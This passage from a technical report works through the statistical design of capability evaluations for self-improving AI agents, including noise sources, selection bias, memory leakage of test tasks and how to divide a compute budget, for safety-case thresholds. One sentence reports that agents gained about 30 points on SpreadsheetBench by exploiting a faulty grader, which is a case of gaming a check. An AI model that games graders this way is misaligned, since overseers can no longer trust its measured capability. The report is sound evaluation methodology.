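where N is the number of lineages of each type and M the number of tests per lineage. For a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the two z values are the familiar 1.96 and 0.84.

The two calculations can give very different answers. On Terminal-Bench, one combination of method and model had σ = 3.6 and τ = 6.0. At those values, detecting a 3.4-point difference between two fixed snapshots takes 18 tests of each. Detecting the same difference between two types of agent takes 67 lineages of each type, tested once. Testing each lineage more thoroughly could reduce that to 49 lineages of each type at best.

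That 3.4-point difference is the median lead that new methods claimed over their strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers. None of those results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one lineage. Across each benchmark as a whole, Zeng and colleagues calculate these requirements for detecting it:

| Benchmark | Lineages per method, one test each | Lineages per method, many tests each |
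|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 |

Most of the variation on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise, so repeated testing reduces the number of lineages needed by 20. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, variation between lineages makes up a larger share of the total, and nine lineages are still needed. One lineage on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens before any final testing, so 23 lineages would use roughly a billion.

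With one lineage and one test per method, the best of four methods would rank first on Terminal-Bench only 33% of the time, compared with 25% if the ranking were random.

Lineage variation also adds to the risk that a safety case has to cover. If copies of an agent average 40% on a hazardous-capability test with τ = 5 points, and their success rates follow a bell curve, about one copy in 44 is above 50%. Even a very precise average over many lineages would not reveal those copies.

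### When scores rise and quality does not

Many self-improving agents test their own changes and keep those that score well. Zeng and colleagues studied how this affects the scores in eight runs each of SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a written skill, and GEPA, which rewrites a prompt. They retested every intermediate version on the same validation tasks, eight times per task instead of once.

The agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 points on the scores that the methods had used to choose versions. In the retests, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The selection rule had picked out lucky scores. A version that happened to score well replaced its predecessor, and the next replacement had to beat that inflated score, so the best recorded score rose without any improvement in the agent's ability.

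The candidates did include better versions. But in a separate pool of 100 skills, choosing between two skills after one attempt at a task picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. When Zeng and colleagues gave SkillOpt-Lite 16 validation attempts per candidate, the average final score on separate test tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. More careful internal testing may therefore make an agent learn faster. A developer should consider this before using growth under one version of the software to predict growth under another.

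Evaluators can avoid the selection effect by running fresh trials at each checkpoint and excluding any score used to choose the snapshot. Fresh trials won't correct a flaw in the test, though, because a faulty grader makes the same mistake on every retest. A pilot can therefore show very little noise and still measure the wrong thing. SpreadsheetBench's released grader treated every formula as an empty cell, so agents gained about 30 points by learning to write plain values. Across the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues studied and repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8 after the repairs.

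### How wrong a small pilot can be

A variance estimated from a few repeats is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation. That assumption looks reasonable for whole-suite scores, since 11 of the 12 groups of runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' study passed a normality test.

| Repeats | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance that the estimate is less than half the true value |
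|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | Under 0.1% |

With three repeats, a noise estimate of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value from 0.8 to 9.4 points. A developer whose estimate was half the true value would run only a quarter of the tests needed, and a design meant to have 80% power would have about 29%.

Trial variance is the easiest of the three to estimate, because every attempt supplies information about p. Each test day provides only one observation of checkpoint noise, however many trials the evaluators run that day, and each lineage provides only one observation of lineage variation. Even with eight lineages, the number Zeng and colleagues usually ran, the confidence interval for the true spread runs from 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate, before evaluation noise is subtracted. So a pilot with a fixed number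 of trials should divide them among more days or more lineages.

### Pilot values for the software-maintenance agent

Suppose the developer of the example agent tests its starting snapshot on five days, with 400 trials a day. The true success rate is 20%, so trial luck alone should give the daily scores a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The observed standard deviation is 2.8 points, so the estimated checkpoint noise is √(2.8² − 2.0²), or about 2 points. But with only five days, the 95% interval for the checkpoint noise runs from zero to about 8 points. If the same 2,000 trials were spread over ten days and gave the same estimate, the upper limit would fall below 6 points.

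The developer uses 2 points as its planning value. For the trial variance it uses 0.21, the value at a success rate of 30%, because the agent's success rate will change during the schedule and 0.21 lies between the 0.16 at the start and the 0.25 at the threshold. Both the agent and these numbers are hypothetical. The standard deviation of a score at one checkpoint is then √(0.21/n + 0.02²), which is 5.0 points with 100 trials and 3.0 points with 400.

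With a trial variance of 0.21 and no checkpoint noise, 400 trials at each of two checkpoints could detect a change of about 9 points. With 2 points of checkpoint noise, the minimum detectable change rises to about 12 points, and no number of trials could bring it below about 8. If the true checkpoint noise were 4 points, which the five-day pilot can't rule out, the minimum with 400 trials would be about 18 points, roughly the same as with 100 trials per checkpoint and no checkpoint noise. The developer should therefore calculate the minimum detectable change for any proposed schedule at both 2 and 4 points of checkpoint noise before running it.

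These two values are enough to answer questions about the one agent the developer is following. To make a claim about every copy it ships, the developer will also have to run several pilot lineages and estimate τ.

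## Choosing the tasks for each checkpoint

The planning value of 0.21 for the trial variance applies when evaluators draw new test tasks from a large pool at every checkpoint. They could instead use the same tasks each time, or keep some and replace the rest. Repeating tasks measures change more precisely, because a hard task tends to be hard at both checkpoints. But an agent that learns in use may remember a repeated task and score higher on it, which would look like growth.

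### What repetition gains

Suppose two snapshots score y₁ and y₂, each with variance σ². Leaving checkpoint noise aside for now, the variance of the change is

Var(y₂ − y₁) = σ² + σ² − 2Cov(y₁, y₂) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. With fresh tasks, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2σ². With repeated tasks and ρ = 0.5, it is σ², a reduction that fresh tasks could match only with twice as many trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for unequal variances. His worked example for a correlation of 0.5 reports a saving of one third, but the formula itself gives one half.

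Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. A ten-point gap between two students means more if they sat the same exam than if they sat exams from different years, because the higher scorer's exam may have been easier. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. By the formula above, that implies a ρ of about 0.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8. Also averaging many attempts at each problem lowered it to between 2 and 4.

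Chance in each attempt limits how high ρ can go. In one of Miller's illustrations, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and chance in a single attempt adds 1/6. If the agent does not change, ρ is 1/3 with one attempt per task and 1/2 with two. But trying 100 tasks once and trying 50 tasks twice both give the difference a variance of 1/300, so a higher ρ is not useful in itself, and it is better to use more tasks and cover a wider range of skills.

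Pairing also does nothing about checkpoint noise, which still adds 2c². For the software-maintenance agent, the minimum detectable change between two checkpoints is:

| Trials per checkpoint | Checkpoint noise | Fresh tasks (ρ = 0) | Same tasks (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 18 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| 400 | None | 9 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 12 points | 10 points |
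| 400 | 4 points | 18 points | 17 points |

For pass-or-fail tasks, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. For example, an agent might pass 20 of 100 tasks at one checkpoint and 32 at the next, with 18 new passes and 6 new failures. If its ability had not changed, each of the 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. An evaluator who ignored the fact that both checkpoints used the same tasks would find a rise of 1.95 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

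These calculations treat tasks as independent, but ten tasks in a hazardous-capability suite may all involve the same kind of software flaw. An agent that learns to exploit that flaw will improve on all ten at once. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by group in such cases. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one. Reusing one fixed set of questions can also give false confidence because, as Wang points out, the resulting curve doesn't show how different the scores would be on another set.

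### When the test gets into the memory

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents perform on tasks they have learned from and on tasks they have never seen. The agents worked through tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and learned only from further failures. After each update, the researchers let the agent retry the failed tasks that had prompted it. They also tested the agent at successive checkpoints on a fixed set of unseen tasks.

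When one agent retried tasks it had failed in an online forum, it solved 11.1% of them, while its success rate on unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. Some retries would have succeeded by luck, and the fall is only two tasks out of 27. But an evaluator who looked only at the retries would have reported that the agent had improved.

Feedback can make the false growth much larger. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent without memory solved 13 tasks. When it could learn from whether its attempts had succeeded, it solved 16 at least once. When it could learn from corrections, it solved 32, including 22 that it had never solved without memory. That is useful at work, but if the 32 were test tasks, the result would be little evidence of how well the agent handles new ones.

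Evaluators can prevent most of this by testing a frozen snapshot, discarding its memory afterwards, and withholding the grades from the agent and from any software that selects its updates. Zhao and colleagues took all these precautions. *EvoDisco* (2026) and *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise keep the memory read-only during tests. In *ManimAgent* (2026), the researchers ran the same tasks on four frozen snapshots, separately from the agent's work, so that the order of its work tasks could not distort the comparison.

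Test tasks can still leak. The agent may meet one in its ordinary work or find the solution on the web, and a developer who reads the failed trials may fix those specific failures. Evaluators should search each snapshot's memory for names and code from the test, and withhold the detailed results from the people who maintain the agent.

*PAST-Bench* (2026) compares scores from runs with and without stored memory, and counts the difference as growth only if it exceeds the effect that control tasks measure for shortcuts such as memorised wording. For the software-maintenance agent, evaluators could rewrite some test programs, keeping the flaw but changing the names and files. If the agent can break the original program but not the rewritten one, it has probably remembered the answer.

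Freezing the memory also hides the agent's ability to learn from one attempt to the next. An agent attacking a company's network could fail on Monday, write down what went wrong and succeed on Tuesday. Giving the agent a scratch memory for each trial doesn't capture this, because nothing carries over to the next attempt. To measure this ability, evaluators can let a disposable copy work through a fixed sequence of related tasks with its memory switched on, then delete the copy. They should report the result separately, because it reflects how fast the agent learns during an attack as well as what it could do at the start.

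### Rotating tasks and planned missing data

Psychologists who test the same people for years also have reasons to limit repetition, since people tire and improve with practice. In a planned missing-data design, researchers leave out some measurements on purpose. Brandmaier, Ghisletta and von Oertzen (2020) describe the most popular version in *Optimal planned missing data design for linear latent growth curve models*. It divides the questions into a common group, X, and three others, A, B and C. Each participant answers X and two of the others, which is a quarter fewer questions if the groups are the same size. The researchers choose at random and in advance which group each participant skips, so the gaps don't depend on anyone's performance and needn't bias the estimates.

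Researchers can leave out whole occasions in the same way. In one design with five possible occasions, every participant attends the first, the last and one in between. This cuts the number of measurements by 40% but, according to Brandmaier and colleagues' formulas, raises the error variance of a participant's estimated growth rate by only 18%. A developer following several lineages could copy this design by testing each lineage at only some checkpoints.

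For a single agent, the developer can apply the idea to tasks. Suppose the software-maintenance agent gets 100 tasks at each of five checkpoints. Half of them form a core that never changes, and the rest come from blocks of 25:

| Checkpoint | Core | Block from the previous checkpoint | New block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | X | None | A and B |
| Task 250 | X | B | C |
| Task 500 | X | C | D |
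| Task 750 | X | D | E |
| Task 1,000 | X | E | F |

This plan needs 200 different tasks, compared with 100 for a fixed set and 500 for fresh tasks every time. Neighbouring checkpoints share 75 tasks, and any two share at least 50. Differences on repeated tasks are less noisy, so the evaluator can give those tasks more weight. With that weighting and no checkpoint noise, the minimum detectable change is about 14 points between neighbouring checkpoints and 15 between the first and last. It is about 13 points for a fixed set and 18 for fresh tasks.

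Rotation is therefore slightly less precise than repetition, but it lets evaluators check for leaks. By task 1,000, the agent has faced the core five times and block F only once. If it does much better on the core than on block F, evaluators should suspect that the core has leaked. This check is weak, though. The gap would have to be about 31 points with 100 trials, or about 16 points with 400, for evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

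The analogy with people is imperfect in several ways. When one participant skips block C, others answer it on the same occasion. With a single agent, there are no other scores to compare, so if it first meets C at task 250, a high score could mean that the agent has improved or that C is easy. However, evaluators can fill the gap later by running C on the saved snapshot from task 0. Snapshots also don't tire, so the reason for rotating tasks is to cover more of them and to look for leaks. Brandmaier and colleagues also assume that earlier testing has no effect on later scores, which would be false if earlier tests leaked into the agent's memory.

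Assigning tasks to checkpoints at random matters for both people and agents. If evaluators replace tasks because the agent has begun to solve them, the task set gets harder over time, and the score can fall even as the agent improves.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

If the developer draws all the blocks at random from one pool, the blocks differ in difficulty only by chance. Tasks written halfway through the schedule may be easier or harder overall than the earlier ones, and running more trials won't correct for that. The developer can correct for it using the core tasks, because the same snapshot attempts both the core and the new block.

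Suppose the snapshot from task 500 passes 30% of the core tasks and 40% of a newly written block. In log-odds, these scores are −0.85 and −0.41, so the new block is easier by 0.44. A later snapshot passes 50% of the new block, a log-odds of zero. Subtracting 0.44 and converting back gives 39% on the core scale. Without the correction, the developer would conclude the agent had reached the threshold.

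The correction is uncertain. With 50 trials on each set, the standard error of the 0.44 is about 0.42, and a shift of one standard error either way would change the 39% to 30% or 49%. Every later score that relies on this correction shares the same error. If each checkpoint shares tasks only with its neighbours, the errors build up from one checkpoint to the next. A permanent core of tasks avoids this because every checkpoint can be compared directly with the first. But if the core leaks into the agent's memory, new tasks will look harder than they are, and the correction will add false growth to their scores too.

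In practice, evaluators can estimate growth and task difficulty together:

log-odds of success on task k = β₀ + β₁x + dₖ

Here x is the agent's experience, and dₖ is how much easier task k is than the average task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model to extend Miller's paired comparison to more than two language models, and the same approach works for several checkpoints. A mixed-effects model of this kind treats task difficulties as draws from one distribution, so a few lucky attempts don't make a task look extremely easy.

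### Bridging a change in the test

A task can change even if its name stays the same. Jarmak, for example, had to abandon a planned pairing because one system would have received the original code and the other a modified copy. To repeat a task properly, evaluators have to keep the task files, model version, prompts, tools, permissions, time limits and grader the same.

The effect of prompting effort on scores is easy to overlook. By the third checkpoint, the evaluators know the tasks better and may write better instructions, which would raise the score even if the agent hasn't changed. Keeping the original instructions and number of attempts prevents this, but the safety case may then rely on an outdated estimate of what a determined user could get the agent to do.

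When evaluators have to change a condition, they should test the same snapshot under both the old and the new one. Suppose they raise the time limit from one hour to two at task 500:

| Snapshot | One-hour limit | Two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 20% | Not tested |
| Task 500 | 30% | 38% |
| Task 750 | Not tested | 44% |

The agent gained 10 points under the old limit and then 6 under the new one, for a total of 16. Subtracting the first score from the last would give 24, because that difference includes the effect of the extra hour as well as growth. The bridge makes the estimate noisier, since it depends on four scores instead of two. If all four tests use the same tasks and have equal noise and correlations, the variance of the total gain is twice what it would be without a bridge. With a second bridge, it would be three times as large.

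If real users can give the agent two hours, the snapshot at task 500 was already more capable than its one-hour score indicated. The developer then has to compare the two-hour scores with the threshold, rather than subtract the 8-point jump, and check whether 50% still marks the same level of danger.

Evaluators should bridge with an early snapshot as well as the latest one, because a change in method can affect strong and weak agents differently. METR (2026), a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, changed its task suite and testing software and then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Two months later, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical analysis that had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Evaluators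 should also keep the result of every trial so that they can apply a new analysis to all the checkpoints without rerunning any tests.

Evaluators can't bridge the old and new conditions once the old one is gone, for instance after a hosting company withdraws a model. They can still run the saved memories and skills on the replacement model to get the early points of the new curve. If the developer also puts that model into its customers' agents, any jump in the score is a real increase in capability, and it brings the agent closer to the threshold even though it isn't learning from experience.

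## Dividing a compute budget between checkpoints, trials and lineages

Suppose the developer of the software-maintenance agent has enough compute for about 600 trials. It could split them between task 0 and task 1,000, or spread them over checkpoints roughly every 50 tasks. The first plan measures total growth more than twice as precisely. If the developer needs to make a claim about every copy it ships, it could instead start more lineages and run fewer trials on each.

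### The variance of a growth rate

Suppose the developer follows N lineages and tests each one at m checkpoints, with n trials per checkpoint. It fits a straight line to each lineage's scores and averages the slopes. The variance of that average is

Var(mean rate) = [σ_s² + (σ_o² + σ_e²/n) / Σ(t − t̄)²] / N

Here t is a checkpoint's position in the agent's sequence of tasks, scaled from 0 at the start to 1 at task 1,000, and t̄ is the average position of the m checkpoints. Time is scaled this way so the rate equals the total growth over 1,000 tasks.

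σ_s² is the variation in growth between lineages, and only a larger N reduces its effect. σ_o² is the checkpoint noise (c² in the pilot calculations), and σ_e² is the variance of a single trial (v in the pilot).

The sum Σ(t − t̄)² adds up the squared distances of the checkpoints from their average position. It is 0.5 for two checkpoints at the ends, 0.625 for five evenly spaced ones and 1.84 for twenty. Going from two checkpoints to twenty makes the sum less than four times as large, because most of the new ones fall near the middle, where they add little information about the slope. A longer observation period helps much more. If the developer spreads the same number of checkpoints over 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000, the sum quadruples and the error that testing adds to the rate per task halves.

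The formula assumes straight-line growth, independent errors at different checkpoints, and separate test days for each lineage. If the developer tests all lineages on the same two days, 2 points of checkpoint noise cause an error of about 2.8 points in average growth, however many lineages there are.

### How many trials to run at each checkpoint

Every checkpoint uses a fixed amount of the testing budget, c_s, regardless of the number of trials. Somebody has to restore the snapshot, set up the machines, confirm that they match the previous test and read the logs. Each trial then uses a further c_e, so a budget B allows m = B/(c_s + c_e n) checkpoints with n trials each.

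If the developer keeps the same pattern of dates as it adds checkpoints, for example half at each end, Σ(t − t̄)² grows in proportion to m. The testing error in the rate is then proportional to

(σ_o² + σ_e²/n)(c_s + c_e n) = σ_o²c_s + σ_e²c_e + σ_o²c_e n + σ_e²c_s/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of trials per checkpoint:

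n* = √(c_s σ_e² / (c_e σ_o²))

Running many trials at each checkpoint is worthwhile when setting up a test takes a lot of compute or when single trials are very noisy. When checkpoint noise is large, the developer should test at more checkpoints and run fewer trials at each.

For the example agent, suppose the fixed compute equals the compute used by 20 trials. With the planning values of 0.21 for the trial variance and 2 points for checkpoint noise, n* = √(20 × 0.21/0.0004), or about 102 trials. A score from 102 trials has a standard error of about 5 points.

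The developer doesn't need to run exactly 102 trials per checkpoint. With 50 or 200, the variance for the same budget is only about 7% higher than at the optimum, and with 25 or 400 it is about 30% higher. This tolerance matters because the pilot's estimate of checkpoint noise is poor. If the true noise is 4 points, the best number is 51 trials, but planning for 102 raises the variance by only about 10%. Repeating the same tasks at every checkpoint also lowers the best number. If the scores at different checkpoints would have a correlation of 0.5 without checkpoint noise, half the trial variance cancels out of the comparison and the best number falls to about 72.

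### Few thorough checkpoints or many cheap ones

Running 102 trials at each of five checkpoints takes as much compute as 610 trials, including set-up. The table compares that plan with two others on the same budget for one lineage, first with the fixed set-up compute and then without it.

| Schedule | Trials per checkpoint | Standard error of total growth | Trials if set-up is free | Standard error if set-up is free |
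|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints, at the ends | 285 | 4.8 points | 305 | 4.7 points |
| Five, evenly spaced | 102 | 6.3 points | 122 | 5.8 points |
| Twenty, evenly spaced | 10 or 11 | 10.5 points | 30 or 31 | 6.3 points |

With the fixed overhead included, the three schedules can detect total growth of at least about 13, 18 and 29 points, respectively, with 80% power. The agent in the example gains 30 points over its working life, so a developer who ran twenty tests would have only just enough power to show that it had improved at all.

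Set-up takes 400 of the 610 units in the twenty-checkpoint plan, which explains most of its disadvantage. If set-up used no compute, that plan would do much better, but it would still do worse than the two-checkpoint plan because most of its trials fall in the middle of the agent's lifetime.

Many small tests can work well if the developer uses them to test the saved snapshots from tasks 0 and 1,000 on several days each. Repeating the tests averages out some of the checkpoint noise. If set-up took no compute, ten test days per snapshot would reduce the standard error to 3.8 points. When set-up uses as much compute as 20 trials, two test days per snapshot reduce it from 4.8 to 4.5 points. The gain is small, but a second day also shows whether something went wrong on the first.

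Two checkpoints, one at the start and one at the end, are enough only if the developer assumes the shape of the learning curve. An agent that gained 30 points in its first 100 tasks gets the same two scores as one that gained them in its last 100.

The developer can keep some checkpoints in the middle but run fewer trials at them than at the ends. For example, 200 trials at each end and about 37 at each of tasks 250, 500 and 750 also uses 610 units. If the developer weights each score by its precision, the standard error of total growth is 5.2 points, compared with 6.3 for five equal tests. Each middle score has a standard error of almost 8 points, so these tests would miss a gentle curve but would probably reveal a jump of 25 points. If a result is surprising, the developer could then test the same snapshot more fully.

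### Participants, visits and instruments

Researchers who study people over time have worked out similar trade-offs. In *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies*, Basagaña and Spiegelman (2022) consider a study that compares two groups, such as smokers and non-smokers, on a limited budget. Each participant's first measurement costs κ times as much as a later one, because it includes recruitment. The study's designers choose how many participants to recruit and how many repeat measurements, r, to take after the first.

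When the two groups differ by a constant amount, the best number of repeats is

r = √((κ − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ) − 1

where ρ is the correlation between two measurements of the same person. This is the rule for n* in different notation. A participant corresponds to a checkpoint, a measurement to a trial and the cost of recruitment to the cost of set-up. If two measurements of the same person agree closely, the researchers learn more by recruiting someone else. In the same way, if checkpoint noise makes all the trials on one day err together, the developer learns more from another test day.

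When the groups change at different rates, the best number of measurements depends on whether the study can run for longer. Basagaña and Spiegelman first assume that everyone within a group changes at the same rate. If measurements come at fixed intervals, it is best to take as many as possible, because each one extends the study. If the study's length is fixed and everyone joins at the same time, more than one repeat measurement is worthwhile only when the first measurement costs over five times as much as each later one. Adding a third measurement halfway between the other two does not change the precision of the estimated rate, but it can help to check whether the change is linear.

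People within a group usually change at different rates, which limits how much extra measurements can help. Measuring each person more often makes the estimate of that person's rate more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between people. Once those differences dominate, power stops rising unless the researchers recruit more people. The term σ_s²/N in the variance formula above sets the same limit for agents.

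Basagaña and Spiegelman illustrate this with lung function data from 133 people in the Dutch village of Vlagtwedde. They plan an 18-year study to detect a 10% difference between smokers and non-smokers in the rate of decline. The budget is $100,000, and the first measurement costs $80 per person.

| Cost of a later measurement | Assumption about people in the same group | Best design | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
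| $16 | Same rate of decline | 1,041 people, 2 measurements each | 79% |
| $16 | Different rates | 1,041 people, 2 measurements each | 70% |
| $4 | Same rate of decline | 657 people, 19 measurements each | 98% |
| $4 | Different rates | 757 people, 14 measurements each | 82% |

When repeat measurements take little compute, the best design depends on what is assumed about individual rates. Basagaña and Spiegelman warn that the best design under one assumption is often poor under another, and recommend checking several assumptions. They study the difference between two groups, while the developer wants to know the average growth of one type of agent. Their advice on repeats still applies, because the relative size of the groups changes the number of people needed but not the best number of measurements per person.

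*LIFESPAN* (Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues, 2015) presents software for planning studies of whether people differ in their rates of change. The software summarises a design by its effective error, which is the error researchers would make if they could measure a person's rate of change directly, in a single measurement. Two designs with the same effective error have the same power for a given number of participants, so a planner can make up for fewer visits with a longer study or a more reliable instrument. Each additional visit helps less than the one before.

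A later paper gives a simple form of this quantity. When people's starting levels differ a lot compared with the noise, as Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018) show in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, the effective error is

σ_eff² = σ_ε² / Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ_ε² is the error variance on one occasion. The testing error in the agent formula has the same form, with σ_o² + σ_e²/n in place of σ_ε². For a study with three evenly spaced visits over four years, this formula makes it easy to compare possible improvements. Increasing the number of visits from three to five has the same effect as keeping three visits and extending the study to about four and a half years. Nine visits over four years are equivalent to three over five and a half.

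Brandmaier and colleagues also divide the error on one occasion into two parts. One part, which corresponds to checkpoint noise, is a disturbance that affects the person on that occasion, such as a bad night's sleep before a memory test. The other, which corresponds to trial noise, is the measurement error of the test itself. A second memory test on the same morning reduces the measurement error but not the effect of the bad night's sleep. For the example agent, trial noise falls to the level of checkpoint noise at 525 trials, and extra trials beyond that help little. Going from 400 to 1,600 trials only cuts the standard error of a score from 3.0 points to 2.3.

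These two papers concern differences between individuals, which changes how to divide the budget. Variation between lineages is noise to a developer estimating average growth, but it is what a developer needs to measure to learn whether some copies grow dangerously fast. Suppose lineages truly differ in total growth with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer tests each twice with 285 trials. The testing error is 4.8 points, so only about half the variance in measured growth rates reflects real differences. According to Brandmaier and colleagues, the strength of the evidence for such differences rises roughly with the square of this fraction, but only linearly with the number of individuals. Thorough tests are therefore more valuable for finding unusual copies than for estimating the average.

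Lineages that began as identical copies have the same starting snapshot, so the developer can test it thoroughly on several days and use the result for all of them. This reduces the testing needed in a way that isn't possible in studies of people.

### Repeated tests against new lineages in practice

*CAN LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) shows what these choices can cost in an experiment with agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The experiment used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. Scores range from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

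Lehmann and Vahdati studied nine combinations of a model and a reasoning setting, with three lineages for each. In every lineage, the model wrote a harness, used it to play five development games, and revised the code twice in response to the results. The model's weights never changed. They saved the original harness and both revisions as snapshots, and tested each snapshot once on 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions.

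Across the 27 lineages, the average score on these held-out games rose from 24.54 to 27.34, a gain of 2.80 points (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35). Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse. The gain on the development games was 8.42 points, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have overestimated the improvement.

The interval is wide because the lineages changed by very different amounts, with a standard deviation of 11.92 points. Three lineages with the same model and setting changed by +33.18, −15.18 and −10.70 points. Differences between models explain little of the uncertainty, since the interval is only slightly narrower when Lehmann and Vahdati resample lineages within each combination of model and setting.

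To see how much of this was evaluation noise, Lehmann and Vahdati tested one final harness ten times. Its scores ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a standard deviation of 3.99 points. They also retested the first and last snapshots of three lineages, three times each. A lineage that had originally gained 33 points gained 31 on average in the retests, and one that had lost 15 lost 17. A third lineage had changed little, and it remained unclear after the retests whether it had improved or worsened. The two large changes were therefore real, although Lehmann and Vahdati had chosen those lineages because their changes were extreme.

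With 27 lineages, the design could detect an average gain of about 6.5 points with 80% power. If every snapshot were as noisy as the one tested ten times, unlimited repeats would lower this only to about 5.9 points. The table uses the more cautious of the two approximations, which gives 6.7 points for the original design. The figures for ten tests per snapshot and for 34 lineages apply the same method to other designs.

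| Design | Approximate total cost | Detectable average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 27 lineages, one test per snapshot | $18,000 | 6.7 points |
| 27 lineages, ten tests per snapshot | $163,000 | 6.0 points |
| 27 lineages, unlimited tests | No limit | 5.9 points |
| 34 lineages, one test per snapshot | $23,000 | 5.9 points |
| 126 lineages, one test per snapshot | $85,000 | 3 points |

Evaluating every snapshot ten times would add about $145,000 to the cost of the study. Adding seven more lineages would bring slightly more precision for less than $5,000.

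The estimate for unlimited repeats depends on the noise in that one harness, which Lehmann and Vahdati chose after seeing the results. If the typical standard deviation were 8 points instead of 4, most of the variation between lineages would be evaluation noise, and unlimited repeats could lower the detectable gain to about 2.1 points. Even then, detecting a gain of about 2.9 points with ten tests per snapshot would cost $163,000, while 126 lineages would detect a gain of 3 points for about half that.

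New lineages are good value here because they cost little to produce. Writing and revising all 27 harnesses cost about $1,350, while playing the games for the development runs and tests cost about $16,130. A lineage's first snapshot cost about $290, including construction, and each later one cost about $190. Under the rule for studies of fixed length, a middle test would be justified only if later tests cost less than a fifth as much as the first.

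Skipping the held-out test of the first revision would have saved roughly $3,800, enough to run the seven extra lineages without that test. But the test made it possible to compare the two steps, with average gains of 1.33 points after the first revision and 1.47 after the second. Both estimates were too uncertain to show whether improvement was speeding up.

### When to pay for another lineage

The software-maintenance agent learns by completing 1,000 tasks, so producing a lineage may cost more than testing it. Let L be the cost of running one lineage and T the amount spent on testing it. The testing error in its rate has variance K/T, where K depends on the noise and the pattern of checkpoints. For a fixed total budget, the variance of the average rate is proportional to

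(σ_s² + K/T)(L + T)

This is smallest when T = √(LK)/σ_s. At that point, the testing error variance divided by the variance between lineages equals the compute used for testing divided by the compute used for running. For example, if running a lineage takes twice as much compute as testing it, the developer should test until the testing error variance is half the variance between lineages.

Suppose total growth varies between lineages with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one work task uses as much compute as one trial, so running a lineage takes 1,000 units. If half the test days fall at each end of the agent's life and each has 102 trials, K is about 1.2. The best testing budget is then about 690 units per lineage, close to the 610 in the earlier comparison. The next table shows a total of 6,440 units divided among different numbers of lineages, with one test day at each end.

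| Lineages | Trials at each checkpoint | Standard error of average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 1,090 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 285 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | About 17 | 6.9 points |

With a single lineage, most of the error comes from variation between lineages. Running six lineages uses almost the whole budget and leaves too few trials to measure the agents' growth.

The best testing budget depends strongly on how much lineages differ (σ_s). If σ_s were 10 points instead of 5, the best testing budget would halve to about 350 units, leaving compute for more lineages. If σ_s were only 2 points, it would rise to about 1,730. Even a rough pilot estimate of σ_s therefore helps in dividing the budget.

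If copies are already working for customers, running them uses none of the evaluation budget. The developer would then do best to test many copies, with only about 50 trials at each checkpoint. The 6,440 units would cover 46 copies and give a standard error of about 1.6 points. This assumes that the developer is allowed to copy customers' agents and that growth still varies by only 5 points between copies. Customers give their agents different work, so the true variation is probably larger, which makes testing many copies even more important.

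If the developer only wants to know about one particular agent, the whole compute budget should go to checkpoints and trials on that agent. Running more lineages makes sense only when the developer's claim covers copies that nobody has tested.

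## Spacing checkpoints to estimate a trend and a gradual acceleration

The developer of the software-maintenance agent also has to decide where to place its trials along the 1,000 tasks. If it assumes that growth follows a straight line, it should test only at the start and the end. To test whether growth is speeding up, it has to move half the trials to the middle, and it then needs about four times as many trials to detect an effect of the same size. These calculations leave out checkpoint noise at first.

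### Why the two ends give the best rate

Let x be the position of a trial, from 0 at the start to 1 at task 1,000, and suppose every trial has the same variance v. With T trials in total, the fitted slope has variance

Var(slope) = v / (T s²)

where s² is the variance of the positions. The developer therefore wants the positions as spread out as possible. For any x between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so

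s² = mean(x²) − x̄² ≤ x̄ − x̄² ≤ 1/4

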